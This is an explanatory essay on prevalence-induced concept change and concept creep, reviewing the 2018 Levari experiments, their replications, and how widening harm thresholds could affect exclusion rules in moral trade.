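# Prevalence-induced concept change and the widening of harm as serious harms decline

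## What is prevalence-induced concept change, and why might it affect which values are excluded?

Prevalence-induced concept change is the tendency to count more borderline cases as members of a category after its clear members have become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) described and named the effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Psychologists know it mainly from experiments in which people judge a long series of items one at a time, deciding, for example, whether each dot is blue or each face looks threatening. People also use categories such as assault, abuse and unethical research to decide what others may do. If those categories also widen as clear cases become rare, a society that succeeds in reducing serious harm may end up forbidding more than it intended.

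Suppose a reviewer on an ethics board, which decides whether researchers may run studies on human volunteers, is reading short proposals and approving or rejecting each one. Early in the session, many are appalling. In one, researchers would have volunteers lick a piece of frozen human faeces and then measure how much mouthwash they used. In a milder one, researchers would give people a plant, tell them it is a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it makes them itch. She hesitates, then approves the milder one. Later in the session, appalling proposals are rare, and most are as harmless as asking people to list cities they would like to visit. She now rejects a proposal about as dubious as the itching plant, though nobody has given her a new rule and she probably thinks she is applying the old one.

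The reviewer is imaginary, but the proposals come from a study by Levari and colleagues. Harvard students in the study reviewed proposals as she did, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones once unethical ones had become rare.

Three terms describe what happened to her. *Prevalence* is the share of the cases a judge sees that come from the clear or upper part of the category's scale. Here the scale runs from ethical to unethical, so prevalence is the share of proposals from the plainly unethical end. It depends on which cases reach the judge, so it can differ from how common such cases are in the world. A magistrate who transfers from a violent district to a quiet one sees prevalence fall, although crime has not changed in either place. A war-crimes prosecutor sees little except atrocities, even if they become rare.

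The *threshold* is the point on a scale, such as severity, above which a judge counts a case as part of the category. The reviewer's threshold was just above the itching plant early on and just below it later. A rule's wording can stay the same while the threshold moves, since "reject unethical studies" does not specify where on the scale "unethical" begins.

A *borderline case* is one near the threshold, on which judges disagree or waver. To find such cases, Levari and colleagues asked several hundred people to rate proposals from 1 (the experiment should definitely not go ahead) to 7 (it definitely should), and classed those with an average above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous. They kept the ambiguous proposals whose ratings varied least, so the cases were mostly ones that people found middling rather than ones that divided them. A modest shift of the threshold changes verdicts only on borderline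 cases. The reviewer would still reject the frozen faeces proposal and approve the list of cities.

Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the category. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas is right to start counting speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who finds few violent crimes should not start counting jaywalking as assault. They also concede that a question like "is this proposal acceptable?" has no objectively correct answer. So if the reviewer treats like cases differently, she has been inconsistent, but her later verdict is not necessarily the wrong one. She may have been too lenient in the morning, when she judged the itching plant proposal alongside the one involving frozen faeces.

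### Occurrence, detection and threshold

Suppose a school reports more bullying this year than ten years ago. Bullying may have become more common, which is a change in occurrence. Staff may have become better at noticing it, or pupils more willing to report it, which is a change in detection. Or staff may now count incidents as bullying that they would not have counted before, which is a change in threshold.

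A little arithmetic shows how far these can diverge. Let n(s) be the number of incidents at severity s, d(s) the fraction of them that come to the staff's notice, and t the threshold. The number of cases the school finds is then

R = Σ n(s) · d(s), summed over every severity s at or above t.

Suppose there are 100 severe incidents, 300 moderate ones and 600 mild ones in the first year. The staff learn of half of each kind and count the severe and moderate ones as bullying, so they record 200 cases. Ten years later, severe incidents have fallen to 10, the numbers of moderate and mild incidents are the same, and the staff still learn of half of each kind. They would record 155 cases under the old threshold, but 455 if they have started to count mild incidents too. The official figure would then have more than doubled, even though severe incidents have fallen by 90% and no kind of incident has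 become more common.

Better detection alone could not have raised the total to 455, because under the old threshold even staff who learned of every incident would have counted only 310. But we can only work this out if we know how many incidents of each severity took place. A reader who sees only the totals, 200 and then 455, cannot tell whether behavior at the school got worse or staff began counting milder incidents.

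Statistics on mental illness raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (2025) notes that the figures can rise for reasons other than a rise in illness, such as a growing tendency to interpret and diagnose human experiences as disorders. (In epidemiology, "prevalence" means the proportion of a population that has a condition, not the share of clear cases that a judge sees.) The study also describes a hypothesis that the three changes reinforce one another: high estimates prompt awareness campaigns, the campaigns encourage people to interpret their troubles as symptoms, and that interpretation makes the troubles more distressing. If this is right, a lower threshold can eventually increase occurrence, and the trend cannot be attributed to just one of the three changes.

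To isolate the threshold, researchers can ask people to judge incidents of the same severity at two different times and see whether their verdicts differ. Experimenters can do this because they choose the mix of cases, so they know what occurred, and they show each case to the participants, so nobody has to search for it. Historians and statisticians seldom have data this well controlled.

### Concept creep

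*Concept creep* is the historical broadening of harm-related concepts, either to new kinds of case or to milder ones. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in 2016, with abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma as his examples. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) uses bullying to show the two directions. In the 1970s researchers applied the word to intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It has since spread *horizontally*, to new kinds of case such as adults' conduct at work and intimidation online, and *vertically*, to less extreme cases such as a single act or an unintentional one.

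The two can be hard to tell apart, since a new kind of case is often a milder one too. Haslam and McGrath (2020), in *The Creeping Concept of Trauma*, distinguish them by whether the concept now covers a new domain of harm or requires less harm in a domain it already covered. Doctors extended "trauma" horizontally when they began to use it for injuries to the mind as well as the body, and a psychic injury is not necessarily milder than a broken leg. Similarly, "refugee" once referred only to people who fled conflict and now also includes people displaced by environmental catastrophe, an example that Haidt (2016), in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus*, reproduces from Haslam's original article.

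Thresholds can also rise. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* (2023) points out that if a concept came to exclude its milder cases, that would be contraction, not creep. Haslam's article opens with a roughly similar claim, made in 1993 by the American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, that his country was "defining deviancy down". He argued that as crime and disorder rose in the 1970s and 1980s, the public came to treat as normal what it would once have found deviant. Moynihan was making a political argument and had not measured anyone's threshold. Still, if people judge conduct against the other conduct they see, we would expect their threshold to rise as serious cases become more common.

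Prevalence-induced concept change is a candidate cause of concept creep, the historical pattern in which words change their meaning over decades in journals, diagnostic manuals and ordinary talk. It occurs in one person's judgments, and in the experiments it happens within a single sitting. Levari and colleagues raise the possibility that it contributes to the historical pattern when they ask why concepts creep. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment around the possible link in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*.

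Prevalence-induced concept change is one of several possible explanations for why concepts of harm have widened. Haslam and colleagues mention that the decline of violence in the West may have led people to apply concepts that had covered only extreme threats to less severe ones. They also mention a growing cultural preoccupation with vulnerability and risk, and the rights movements of the 1960s. Haslam and McGrath add that some people redraw definitions on purpose, to stigmatise behaviour that others tolerate. For example, a campaigner who argues openly that a single act should count as bullying has moved the threshold, possibly for reasons unrelated to how rare bullying has become.

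The laboratory effect also differs from the historical pattern in two ways. First, the experiments use a single scale, from purple to blue or from ethical to unethical, so they bear at most on vertical creep. They don't explain why a word for playground aggression came to apply in boardrooms. Second, Haslam's claim is about harm, whereas the laboratory effect is supposed to hold for blue dots as well. If falling prevalence were the whole explanation of concept creep, concepts unrelated to harm should also broaden when their clear instances become rare. Anyone who thinks that only harm-related concepts have broadened therefore needs a further cause, such as a rising concern with harm itself.

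Haslam and colleagues see both gains and losses in concept creep. When people began to count negligent parenting as abuse, they recognised a real problem that others had ignored. But broad concepts may also lead people to trivialise severe harms or restrict what others can say.

### Moral trade and exclusion rules

People who disagree about what the world should contain may fight for control or negotiate. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals for power may each do better, in expectation, by compromising than by fighting for everything. One form of compromise is *moral trade*, an exchange between parties with different moral views that each considers an improvement by its own standards.

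*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a trade between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares more about reducing the suffering of farmed animals than about fighting poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Both are pleased with the bargain, though neither has changed their moral views.

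Some writers have applied the idea to the very long term, when people or their descendants may be able to settle other star systems. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, describes one such scenario. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the transition to advanced AI might go. In the scenario, most people have fairly ordinary moral views, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia while the minority took all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine without having to convert the other.

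Sharing the future is less appealing if one of the groups wants to fill its galaxy with torture victims. A trade is sure to be an improvement only by the values of those who make it. Ord warns that it may make things worse according to the moral views of people who took no part. The victims took no part either. Forethought raises a related danger, that one group might threaten to do what another abhors in order to extract resources from it, and urges people to try hard to prevent such threats even if prevention requires sacrifices. So most people who like the idea of sharing the future will want some exceptions. An *exclusion rule* denies some values a share of resources or influence because of the harm that acting on them would do.

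Anyone who proposes such a rule must say how harmful is too harmful. Torture for its own sake is an easy case. Farming animals in bad conditions is harder, as is raising children in a sect that forbids them to leave, and many milder practices seem cruel to some people and ordinary to others. The idea of moral trade does not settle where the threshold should be. A threshold that is too high permits real cruelty, while one that is too low excludes people with whom the others could have reached an agreement. Forethought treats the second outcome as a serious risk, since a majority could ban something it doesn't much care for but a minority values highly. A companion piece, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, compares this to today's drug laws. To a hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only good, a country that outlaws MDMA has arguably banned one of the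 best things money can buy.

An exclusion rule therefore has a threshold, and somebody has to apply it case by case, as the reviewer did with her proposals. If advanced AI suppressed massacre, torture and other serious atrocities, the people applying the rule would hardly ever see one. If their threshold then moved as hers did, the rule would come to cover milder and milder conduct. Some values that the people who wrote it had meant to admit would then lose their share of the future, even though nobody had decided to exclude them.

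## What did the 2018 experiments find?

Levari and colleagues ran seven studies, all with students at Harvard University. In each, participants answered the same yes-or-no question hundreds of times, and partway through the researchers changed how often the answer was clearly yes. Five studies used coloured dots, one used faces and one used research proposals. Judging the colour of dots is very different from judging harm, but the researchers could control the dots precisely, and they used them for every test of whether people can resist prevalence-induced concept change.

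### The dot task

In Study 1, participants judged whether dots on a screen were blue by pressing one of two keys, "blue" or "not blue". Each dot appeared on a grey background for half a second, followed by a question mark that stayed until the participant pressed a key. After ten practice trials, participants did this 1,000 times, with a chance to rest after every 50. They got no feedback on their answers.

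The dots came in 100 shades from very purple to very blue, which the researchers divided at the midpoint into a purple half and a blue half. For the stable group, the computer drew from both halves with equal probability throughout. The decreasing group saw the same mix for the first 200 trials. The share of dots from the blue half then fell to 40%, 28% and 16%, for 50 trials each, and was 6% from trial 351 to the end. On average, they would have seen 100 dots from the blue half in the first 200 trials and 12 in the last 200.

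The researchers compared how often participants called each shade blue in the first 200 trials and in the last 200. In the stable group, the answers were nearly identical, so tiredness or practice alone probably doesn't change people's judgments in this task. In the decreasing group, participants later called some shades blue that they had at first called not blue.

This first result comes from only 21 students, about ten in each group, after the researchers excluded one who had a minor medical problem during the session. A thousand answers from each person make a change in that person's judgments easy to detect, but ten people are a weak basis for claims about people in general. The researchers took precautions in every study by setting a minimum sample size in advance, recruiting until the end of the academic term, and analysing the data only after that.

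### What the coefficients measure

Early and late answers differed mainly in the middle of the colour range, as we would expect if the threshold had moved.

Suppose dots range from 0 (very purple) to 1 (very blue), and a participant's chance of answering "blue" rises along an S-shaped curve. Her threshold is the point where she is equally likely to answer "blue" or not. If it drops from 0.5 to 0.4 on a moderately steep curve, her chance of calling a dot at 0.45 blue rises from 38% to 62%. For a dot at 0.05, it rises only from 1% to 3%, and for a dot at 0.95, it was already 99%.

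Levari and colleagues tested for the change with a regression on the log-odds of answering "blue". Apart from terms that give each participant her own starting point and her own drift over the session, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1C + β2S + β3T + β4CS + β5CT + β6ST + bCST

Here p is the probability of answering "blue", C is the group (say 0 for stable and 1 for decreasing), S is the dot's position between purple and blue, and T is the trial number. The last term, the *three-way interaction*, measures how differently the relation between colour and answers changed over the session in the two groups. In Study 1, b was 12.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.85 to 16.09, so the change differed between the groups.

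The coefficient of 12.50 is in log-odds, not percentage points, and its size depends on how the researchers scaled colour and trial number. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, call it uninformative about the size of the effect. They gave the dot and research-proposal tasks to new participants and described some of the changes in percentages. Among younger adults in the decreasing group, the share who answered "blue" for a dot a third of the way from purple to blue rose from 19% at the start to 73% at the end. The share who would have forbidden a comparable research proposal rose from 33% to 50%. The first increase is about three times the second, but the coefficient for the dot task (25.74) is more than twenty times the one for the proposal task (1.19).

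The coefficient also doesn't directly measure how far the threshold moved. In the invented example above, the log-odds of "blue" rise by 1 for dots of every colour. The CT term would capture that change, and b would be zero. A positive b means the curve became steeper over the session in the decreasing group, relative to the stable group. That can happen when people keep rejecting the purplest dots but start to accept dots in the middle. We need the curves as well as b to establish that the threshold fell.

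| Study | What participants judged | Participants analysed | Change in prevalence | b (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots | 21 | Blue falls from 50% to 6% | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| 2 | Dots | 39 | Same fall, with a warning | 21.74 (17.83 to 25.77) |
| 3 | Dots | 91 | Same fall, no instruction | 21.98 (18.44 to 25.49) |
| | | | Same fall, instruction to be consistent | 27.84 (23.72 to 31.88) |
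| | | | Same fall, instruction and possible bonus | 15.34 (12.13 to 18.38) |
| 4 | Dots | 37 | Gradual fall from 50% to 6% | 15.92 (11.63 to 20.36) |
| | | | Abrupt fall from 50% to 6% | 15.26 (11.04 to 19.45) |
| 5 | Dots | 22 | Blue rises from 6% to 50% | −8.13 (−12.31 to −4.05) |
| 6 | Faces | 48 | Threatening faces fall from 50% to 6% | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
| 7 | Research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals fall from 33.3% to about 4% | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

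Each coefficient compares a group whose prevalence changed with a stable group in the same study.

### Warning, payment and the pace of change

Participants in Study 1 knew only that some blocks of trials might contain many blue dots and others few. They may have assumed that about half the dots would be blue overall and, when blue dots became scarce, relaxed their standard for blue to keep their count near half. In Study 2, the researchers told the decreasing group that blue dots were "going to become less common" and told the stable group that the mix would not change. The effect appeared again, so a mistaken belief about the mix is not enough to explain it.

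Later descriptions make this warning sound stronger than it was. According to Harvard Gazette's *We solved the problem! Now let's unsolve it* (2018), the effect persisted even when participants "were warned of the tendency". In their abstract, Levari and colleagues write that participants were "forewarned about it", where "it" is the concept change. But the instructions for Study 2 were about the dots and did not warn participants that their own idea of blue might drift. The warning was like telling someone that serious crime is falling. The researchers did not test the equivalent of telling her that her standards tend to tighten when crime falls.

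Study 3 had 800 trials instead of 1,000 and four groups. The share of blue dots stayed the same for one group, while blue dots became rare for the other three. The first of these three got the usual instructions. The experimenters told the second that, once they had judged a dot, they should "respond the same way if you see it again later in the study". The third got the same instruction and an offer of $10 for each of the five most consistent participants.

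The effect appeared in all three groups. The coefficient b, which compares each group with the stable group, was 21.98 with no instruction, 27.84 with the instruction, and 15.34 with the instruction and the possible bonus. On this measure, the possible bonus weakened the effect but did not remove it. The coefficient was significantly larger with the instruction alone than with no instruction, and the researchers do not explain why.

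We should be careful about ranking the groups. Study 4 repeated Study 3's comparison of a stable group with a gradually decreasing group, under the same conditions. The coefficient was 21.98 in Study 3 and 15.92 in Study 4. That difference of about 6 is nearly as large as the difference of 6.64 between the group that could win money and the group with no instruction. We can more safely conclude that the effect persisted despite the offer of money than that the offer weakened it by any particular amount.

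In *Your brain is always looking for problems, according to new research*, an article for a general audience, Levari (2018) also argues that the behaviour "isn't entirely under conscious control", because otherwise people would have stayed consistent to earn the prize. The inference is reasonable up to a point, but the prize was small, and participants who didn't expect to finish in the top five had little reason to try harder. Consistency was also difficult, because participants would have had to remember how they had judged one of 100 very similar shades several hundred trials earlier, without feedback. Some may have tried hard to be consistent but had nothing reliable to compare the dots with.

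Study 4 mainly tested whether the decline had to be gradual to produce the effect. If people accept a drifting standard only because each step is too small to notice, a sudden drop should alert them. For one group, the share of blue dots dropped straight from 50% to 6% after trial 200. The coefficient for this group was 15.26, not significantly different from the gradual group's 15.92. With 37 participants in three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but the effect clearly persisted after an abrupt change.

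In Study 5, the researchers reversed the schedule, so that blue dots made up 6% of the first 200 trials and then rose in steps to 50%. Participants became less likely to call dots in the middle of the range blue (b = −8.13), so the effect is not a general tendency to say "blue" more often during a session. This laboratory result also parallels Moynihan's complaint that people stop counting milder deviance as deviance once serious deviance is common.

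### Threatening faces

In Study 6 the researchers moved from colour to a social judgment, showing participants computer-generated faces and asking whether each person was a threat. Alexander Todorov and colleagues had earlier generated a large set of faces at random and had people rate how threatening each one was. Levari's team blended the lowest-rated and highest-rated faces in small steps to make a series of 60 that ran from not very threatening to very threatening.

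The procedure otherwise followed the dot task. Each face appeared for half a second, participants pressed "threat" or "no threat", and the session lasted 800 trials. In the decreasing group, the share of faces from the more threatening half fell from 50% to 6% on the same schedule as the blue dots in Study 3. The researchers excluded one participant who reported a form of face blindness, which left 48 for analysis.

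Once threatening faces became rare, participants in the decreasing group began to judge some faces as threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. Participants in the stable group judged the same faces much as they had at the start. The three-way interaction was again positive (b = 4.84), but for the reasons above we cannot conclude that the effect was a quarter or a fifth as large as with dots.

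The supplement to the paper refers to a face's "objective threateningness". Levari and colleagues use this phrase for both the average rating people gave a face and its position in the blended series, and they used position in the analysis. They acknowledge that threateningness is inherently subjective. None of the faces belonged to a real person, so participants could not be wrong about whether the target was a threat. The study shows that participants treated the same picture differently at different times, but it does not measure whether they were better at spotting dangerous people at the beginning or at the end.

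Still, the result extends the effect beyond colour. People use the category "threat" to decide whom to avoid, report or restrain, and students in this study began applying it to faces they had earlier judged non-threatening, although the faces had not changed.

### Research proposals

Study 7, the ethics study, most closely resembles a decision about what to permit. Levari recalls that he and his colleagues wondered whether they had found a quirk of the visual system. They doubted that moral judgments would shift in the same way, since a person who thinks violence is wrong today should still think so tomorrow, however much of it she sees. Co-author Daniel Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette that the ethics study was perhaps the most socially relevant of the seven.

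Ethicality, unlike colour, cannot be measured with an instrument, so the researchers first built a scale from people's ratings. They wrote 381 short research proposals, averaging about 25 words, and recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated the ethicality of 76 proposals from 1 to 7. The researchers told raters to assume that the volunteers in the proposed studies were paid adults who could withdraw at any time, and that scientists who deceived volunteers would always tell them the truth afterwards.

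After excluding five raters who failed an attention check, the researchers averaged the ratings for each proposal and called the result its "objective ethicality", a name they describe as a convenience. The score is the average opinion of a pool of online workers, and a different society or a panel of professional ethicists might have ordered the proposals differently.

The researchers gave fifteen of the proposals to every rater to check how far the raters agreed. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was 0.85, which they describe as very close agreement. This may be too generous, because alpha tends to rise with the number of ratings that go into it, and individual raters can still disagree a good deal when it is high. The researchers did, however, keep the proposals that divided raters least.

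The researchers sorted the proposals into three classes by average score: ethical (above 6), such as the list of cities; ambiguous (above 4 and up to 6), such as the itching plant; and unethical (4 or below), such as the frozen faeces.

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average raters leaned towards allowing every proposal in the ambiguous class. The unethical class begins at the midpoint and can include proposals that raters found only doubtful. The researchers chose these boundaries partly to have enough proposals in each class. The final set contained 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical proposals.

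Eighty-four students then played the part of a reviewer on an institutional review board, the American term for a research ethics board. They read 240 proposals one at a time and pressed "approve" or "reject", with no time limit. In the stable group, a third of the proposals came from the unethical class throughout. In the decreasing group, the share was also a third for the first 96 trials, then fell to 25%, 16.6% and 8.3% over the next three blocks of 24 trials, and was about 4% for the last 72.

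The researchers compared the first 48 decisions with the last 48. Students in the decreasing group rejected ambiguous proposals more often in the last 48, while students in the stable group rejected them about equally often in both. The coefficient was 5.10, with an interval from 3.09 to 7.10. Here too, the early and late curves differed mainly in the middle of the scale.

In the dot study, the same shade of blue could appear many times in 1,000 trials. The ethics study had more proposals than trials, so the evidence of inconsistency comes largely from comparing different proposals with similar scores. The researchers call such proposals "ethically identical", but two proposals with the same average score can raise different concerns. For example, one might involve a lie and the other a mild electric shock. Such differences are unlikely to have produced the result, because the stable group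 showed no comparable change, but they make it harder to say that any one student contradicted herself.

The effect may also be weaker in the ethics task than with colours. Devine and colleagues report that Robert Wilson, who fitted a model of sequential choice to the 2018 data, observed the smallest effects in the ethics task. That task was also the slowest, with about five seconds between proposals, compared with less than a second between dots. Slower decisions might reduce the effect, or moral judgments might be more stable for some other reason. The seven studies can't separate these possibilities because the researchers never varied the pace of a task while keeping its subject the same.

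### "Innocuous" or "ambiguous"?

In the abstract, Levari and colleagues write that when unethical requests became rare, participants began to see "innocuous requests as unethical". Gilbert also used the word "innocuous" when he described the study to the press. In the main text, however, the researchers say that participants rejected more *ethically ambiguous* proposals.

The two descriptions would support different worries. Reviewers rejected more proposals like the itching-plant study, in which researchers deceive volunteers and cause them discomfort. A sensible reviewer could object to that study on the first trial, or approve it because the discomfort is minor and the researchers will explain everything afterwards. If reviewers had instead started to reject studies in which people list cities they would like to visit, they would have lost any recognisable standard of research ethics.

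In Study 7, the additional rejections came mainly from proposals that were open to dispute from the start. This finding is narrower than the abstract suggests, but still troubling for anyone who has to apply a rule consistently. On these results, a borderline proposal's chance of approval would depend partly on how many clearly unethical ones the reviewer had recently read.

### Students, stakes and correct answers

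All seven samples came from one university, and their average ages ranged from about 18 to 22 or 23. In the ethics study, 66 of the 84 students were women. No members of real ethics boards took part. A real board usually reads a long protocol, discusses it and may ask the applicant for changes, whereas these students read a couple of sentences and pressed one of two keys. They worked alone, so no colleague could overrule them, and they gave no reasons that they might have had to reconcile with later decisions.

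The students' verdicts also had no effect on anyone's grant or welfare. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful and so more consistent. They might also make reviewers stricter after a period with few unethical proposals, if they feared blame for approving a bad study. The 2018 experiments give no evidence on which is more likely.

Each participant attended a single session. Prevalence fell within minutes, and the researchers measured the change while participants were still seeing the new mix. They did not test whether the wider category lasted. If participants returned to their original threshold as soon as they left the laboratory, the effect would be a poor model of a change in social standards that lasts for decades.

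The lack of correct answers also limits the analysis. In a typical detection experiment, such as listening for a faint tone, the experimenter knows when the tone was present. She can use the hits and false alarms to calculate how well a listener tells tone from silence (d′) and how much evidence he needs before he says yes (c). Levari and colleagues could not calculate either in the usual way, because there is no correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue or an ambiguous proposal is unacceptable. They write that participants began to "see" purple dots as blue, but they recorded only key presses. A student might press "blue" because the dot looks bluer to her, or because she has become more willing to call a dot blue even though it looks the same as before.

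Only the colour studies tested whether participants could resist the effect. The researchers told participants who judged faces or proposals only that the mix might vary, and did not instruct them to be consistent or offer them money. The students in the ethics study, Study 7, may not have thought of consistency as part of the job. A reviewer who knew she had to judge the last proposal of the day by the same standard as the first might do better, but Study 7 did not test this.

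## Has the effect been replicated?

A *direct replication* repeats an experiment with new participants and as few changes as possible. An *extension* applies the same design to a new category. We should doubt the original result if new participants judge the same dots and their answers don't change. But if people judge body size and their answers don't change, the dot result may still be right, because the effect may not extend to body size.

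Psychologists seem to have run more extensions than direct replications. They have tested the effect with judgements of mental illness, body size, emotions and invented characters, among other things. Few have repeated the original 2018 tasks, and those who have mostly chose the one with coloured dots.

### Colour

Devine and colleagues ran their ageing study in Montreal. They analysed data from 120 people, half aged 18 to 35 and half aged 60 or older. Within each age group, they randomly assigned people to a stable or a decreasing condition. Everyone judged 800 dots and 240 research proposals, using the materials from 2018.

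With dots, the effect appeared in both age groups, but it was significantly stronger in younger adults (coefficient 25.74) than in older ones (17.44). In the decreasing condition, the share of older adults who called a dot blue when it was a third of the way from purple to blue rose from 30% in the first 200 trials to 58% in the last 200. Among younger adults, it rose from 19% to 73%. So the colour result holds in another city and in people whose average age was about 70. The confirmation isn't fully independent, since Levari was one of the co-authors.

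Mühlbauer (2025), in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two further experiments in which changing the frequency of blue stimuli shifted people's answers. She objects that the 2018 studies ignored differences in where people place the boundary of blue, and looked at how each person's boundary moved. Her report is a conference abstract without sample sizes or coefficients, so we can't judge how precise the results are.

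Mühlbauer also had people judge how similar colours were without putting them into categories. In one condition, half the colours came from each of two categories, and in the other, 90% came from one of them. The perceived similarities differed between the conditions. This is some evidence that the mix of colours affects more than which key people press. The 2018 experiments left open whether it does.

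There has also been at least one failed replication. *Prevalence-induced concept change*, from the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a network that promotes open research methods, is an entry in a public list of studies that researchers would like to see repeated. Lukas Roeseler, who nominated the 2018 paper, commented in March 2026 that he had reproduced Study 1, the first dot experiment. Reproducing a result usually means getting it again from the original data. He added that a student he supervised had tried to replicate the study online with new participants and failed. In August 2026 he was still looking for collaborators to run more replications.

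This result is hard to interpret because Roeseler's comment gives no sample size or estimate, so the student may have found clear evidence of no effect or simply had too few participants. Online participants also use different screens, which matters when they have to tell apart 100 shades between purple and blue, and they may pay less attention over hundreds of trials than students in a laboratory. Roeseler recommends running new replications in laboratories if possible. But if the effect appears only with a good screen and a quiet room, we should be less confident that it occurs in ordinary life.

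### Research proposals

The research-proposal task is closer to our question than the dots task because an exclusion rule requires people to judge what is permissible. A direct replication of the research-proposal task in the Montreal study found the effect in younger adults, with a coefficient of 1.19 (p < .0001). For older adults, the coefficient was 0.21, which is not significantly different from zero (p = .13).

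Devine and colleagues tested the difference between the two groups directly, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other isn't enough to show that the groups differ. The difference was significant (p = .0004), so older adults seem to have been less susceptible to the effect in this sample.

How much less is unclear, because the researchers' example in percentages is garbled. For a proposal that the original raters had placed about a third of the way up the ethical scale, 44% of older adults "would not allow" the study at the start, and 42% "would allow" it at the end. Taken literally, these figures mean that refusals rose from 44% to 58%, nearly as large an increase as the one among younger adults. If the second figure was also meant to be refusals, they fell slightly, from 44% to 42%. Only the second reading fits well with a coefficient close to zero.

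Before the experiment, Devine and colleagues saw reasons to expect older adults' judgments to be either more or less stable than younger adults'. Older people tend to repeat earlier responses even when circumstances change, which would keep their judgments stable. They also tend to rely more on cues around them and less on their own memory of a category, which would make their judgments shift with the mix of cases. The dot results favoured the first idea. When the researchers fitted a model of how each answer depends on earlier answers and earlier dots, older adults' past answers had more influence on their next ones than younger adults' did. But the model showed no notable age differences in the proposal task, so repetition doesn't explain why older adults were steadier there.

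Older adults also took an average of 2.4 seconds longer than younger adults over each proposal. Perhaps they were trying harder to be consistent, in which case deliberate effort might protect people against the effect. Or they may just have been slower readers, and the longer gaps between proposals may have made earlier ones less influential. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they didn't control how long participants took.

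This matters for exclusion rules because judges, legislators and members of ethics boards are usually older than undergraduates. If people's judgments become steadier with age, the 2018 results overstate how much these officials' judgments would shift. It would be rash to assume this, though, because only about 30 older adults were in the decreasing condition. They had also volunteered for a laboratory study, so they may differ from people who make such decisions for a living.

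### Mental illness

Speerforck and colleagues modelled their experiment on the research-proposal study but replaced the proposals with short descriptions of a person. About a thousand people in Germany first rated how far each description represented mental illness. The descriptions ranged from a person who cannot tell whether things are real or happening in their mind to a person who smacks while eating. A person who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw fell in between.

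The researchers then asked students whether each of 240 descriptions was part of a mental illness. They left out students of medicine and psychology, whose training might have influenced their answers. Of the 138 students in the analysis, 71 saw a constant mix. For the other 67, the share of descriptions from the "mentally ill" class fell from a third to about 4%, on much the same schedule as the unethical proposals in 2018.

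Students in the decreasing condition became more inclined to answer "mental illness" than those in the stable condition did. The coefficient was 0.51 (p = .02), which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.66. If a description had a 50% chance of being judged a mental illness, an effect of this size would raise that chance to 62%.

This coefficient is for the significant interaction of condition and trial number, not the three-way interaction that Levari and colleagues tested. Speerforck and colleagues compared models by how well they fitted the data, and the best one had no three-way interaction. The two-way term captures an equal rise in log-odds across the whole scale.

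This could be better evidence that the threshold moved, because a simple shift of the curve would produce this kind of rise. But it doesn't confirm the 2018 statistical result, and a p-value of .02 is less impressive when the model was chosen for its fit than it would be for a single test planned in advance. The researchers call the study exploratory. Their graph also shows a noticeable change for clear cases of mental illness as well as ambiguous ones, which is odd because judgments of clear cases should have had little room to change.

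Speerforck and colleagues estimated that their test had a statistical power of about 65%. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. They calculated it afterwards from the effect they had observed, so it adds little to the p-value. It does suggest that even if the true effect is exactly the size they observed, about one in three repetitions with the same sample size would fail to reach significance. No repetition seems to have been published so far.

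### Women's bodies

In 2022 Sean Devine and three co-authors extended the design to body size in a study of 419 young women. Each woman saw 800 computer-generated female bodies for half a second each and judged whether they were overweight. In one group, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%, so heavier bodies became rare. The researchers predicted that women in this group would start to call average bodies overweight, and concluded that they did (three-way interaction 3.85, 95% interval 3.10 to 4.61). They had also expected women to apply the wider category to their own bodies, but found no support for that.

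Clearer Thinking, an organisation whose Transparent Replications project repeats randomly chosen papers from prestigious journals, ran the experiment again in 2024. Its team analysed 201 women and got a coefficient of 0.53, with an interval from −0.38 to 1.43. The interval includes zero, so the result did not replicate. (The team's report gives a standard error of 1.81, but that is the width of the interval. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.46.)

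Both teams blame the choice of images. The original researchers divided the images at a body mass index (BMI) of 19.79 because they expected bodies near that point to be the most ambiguous. But in the original data, women judged the first image above the dividing line, with a BMI of 21.55, "not overweight" 96% of the time. The women disagreed mainly about bodies with BMIs from about 23 to 32. These were all in the "overweight" half, so they became rare along with the very heavy bodies.

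As a result, the women whose judgments were supposed to change rarely saw the images that could reveal a change. By Clearer Thinking's counts, each of these women saw any of the five most ambiguous images only about twice in her last 200 trials. The dot task did not have this problem because its ambiguous dots were mostly in the purple half, so people saw more ambiguous dots when blue dots became rare.

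The mistake also affected the replication's sample size. The original researchers had estimated from simulations that 140 participants would give an 89% chance of detecting the effect, and Clearer Thinking chose 200 to be safe. But the simulations assumed that the images near the dividing line would be the most sensitive. The original study had 419 participants because its other hypotheses required a larger sample, so nobody had noticed the error.

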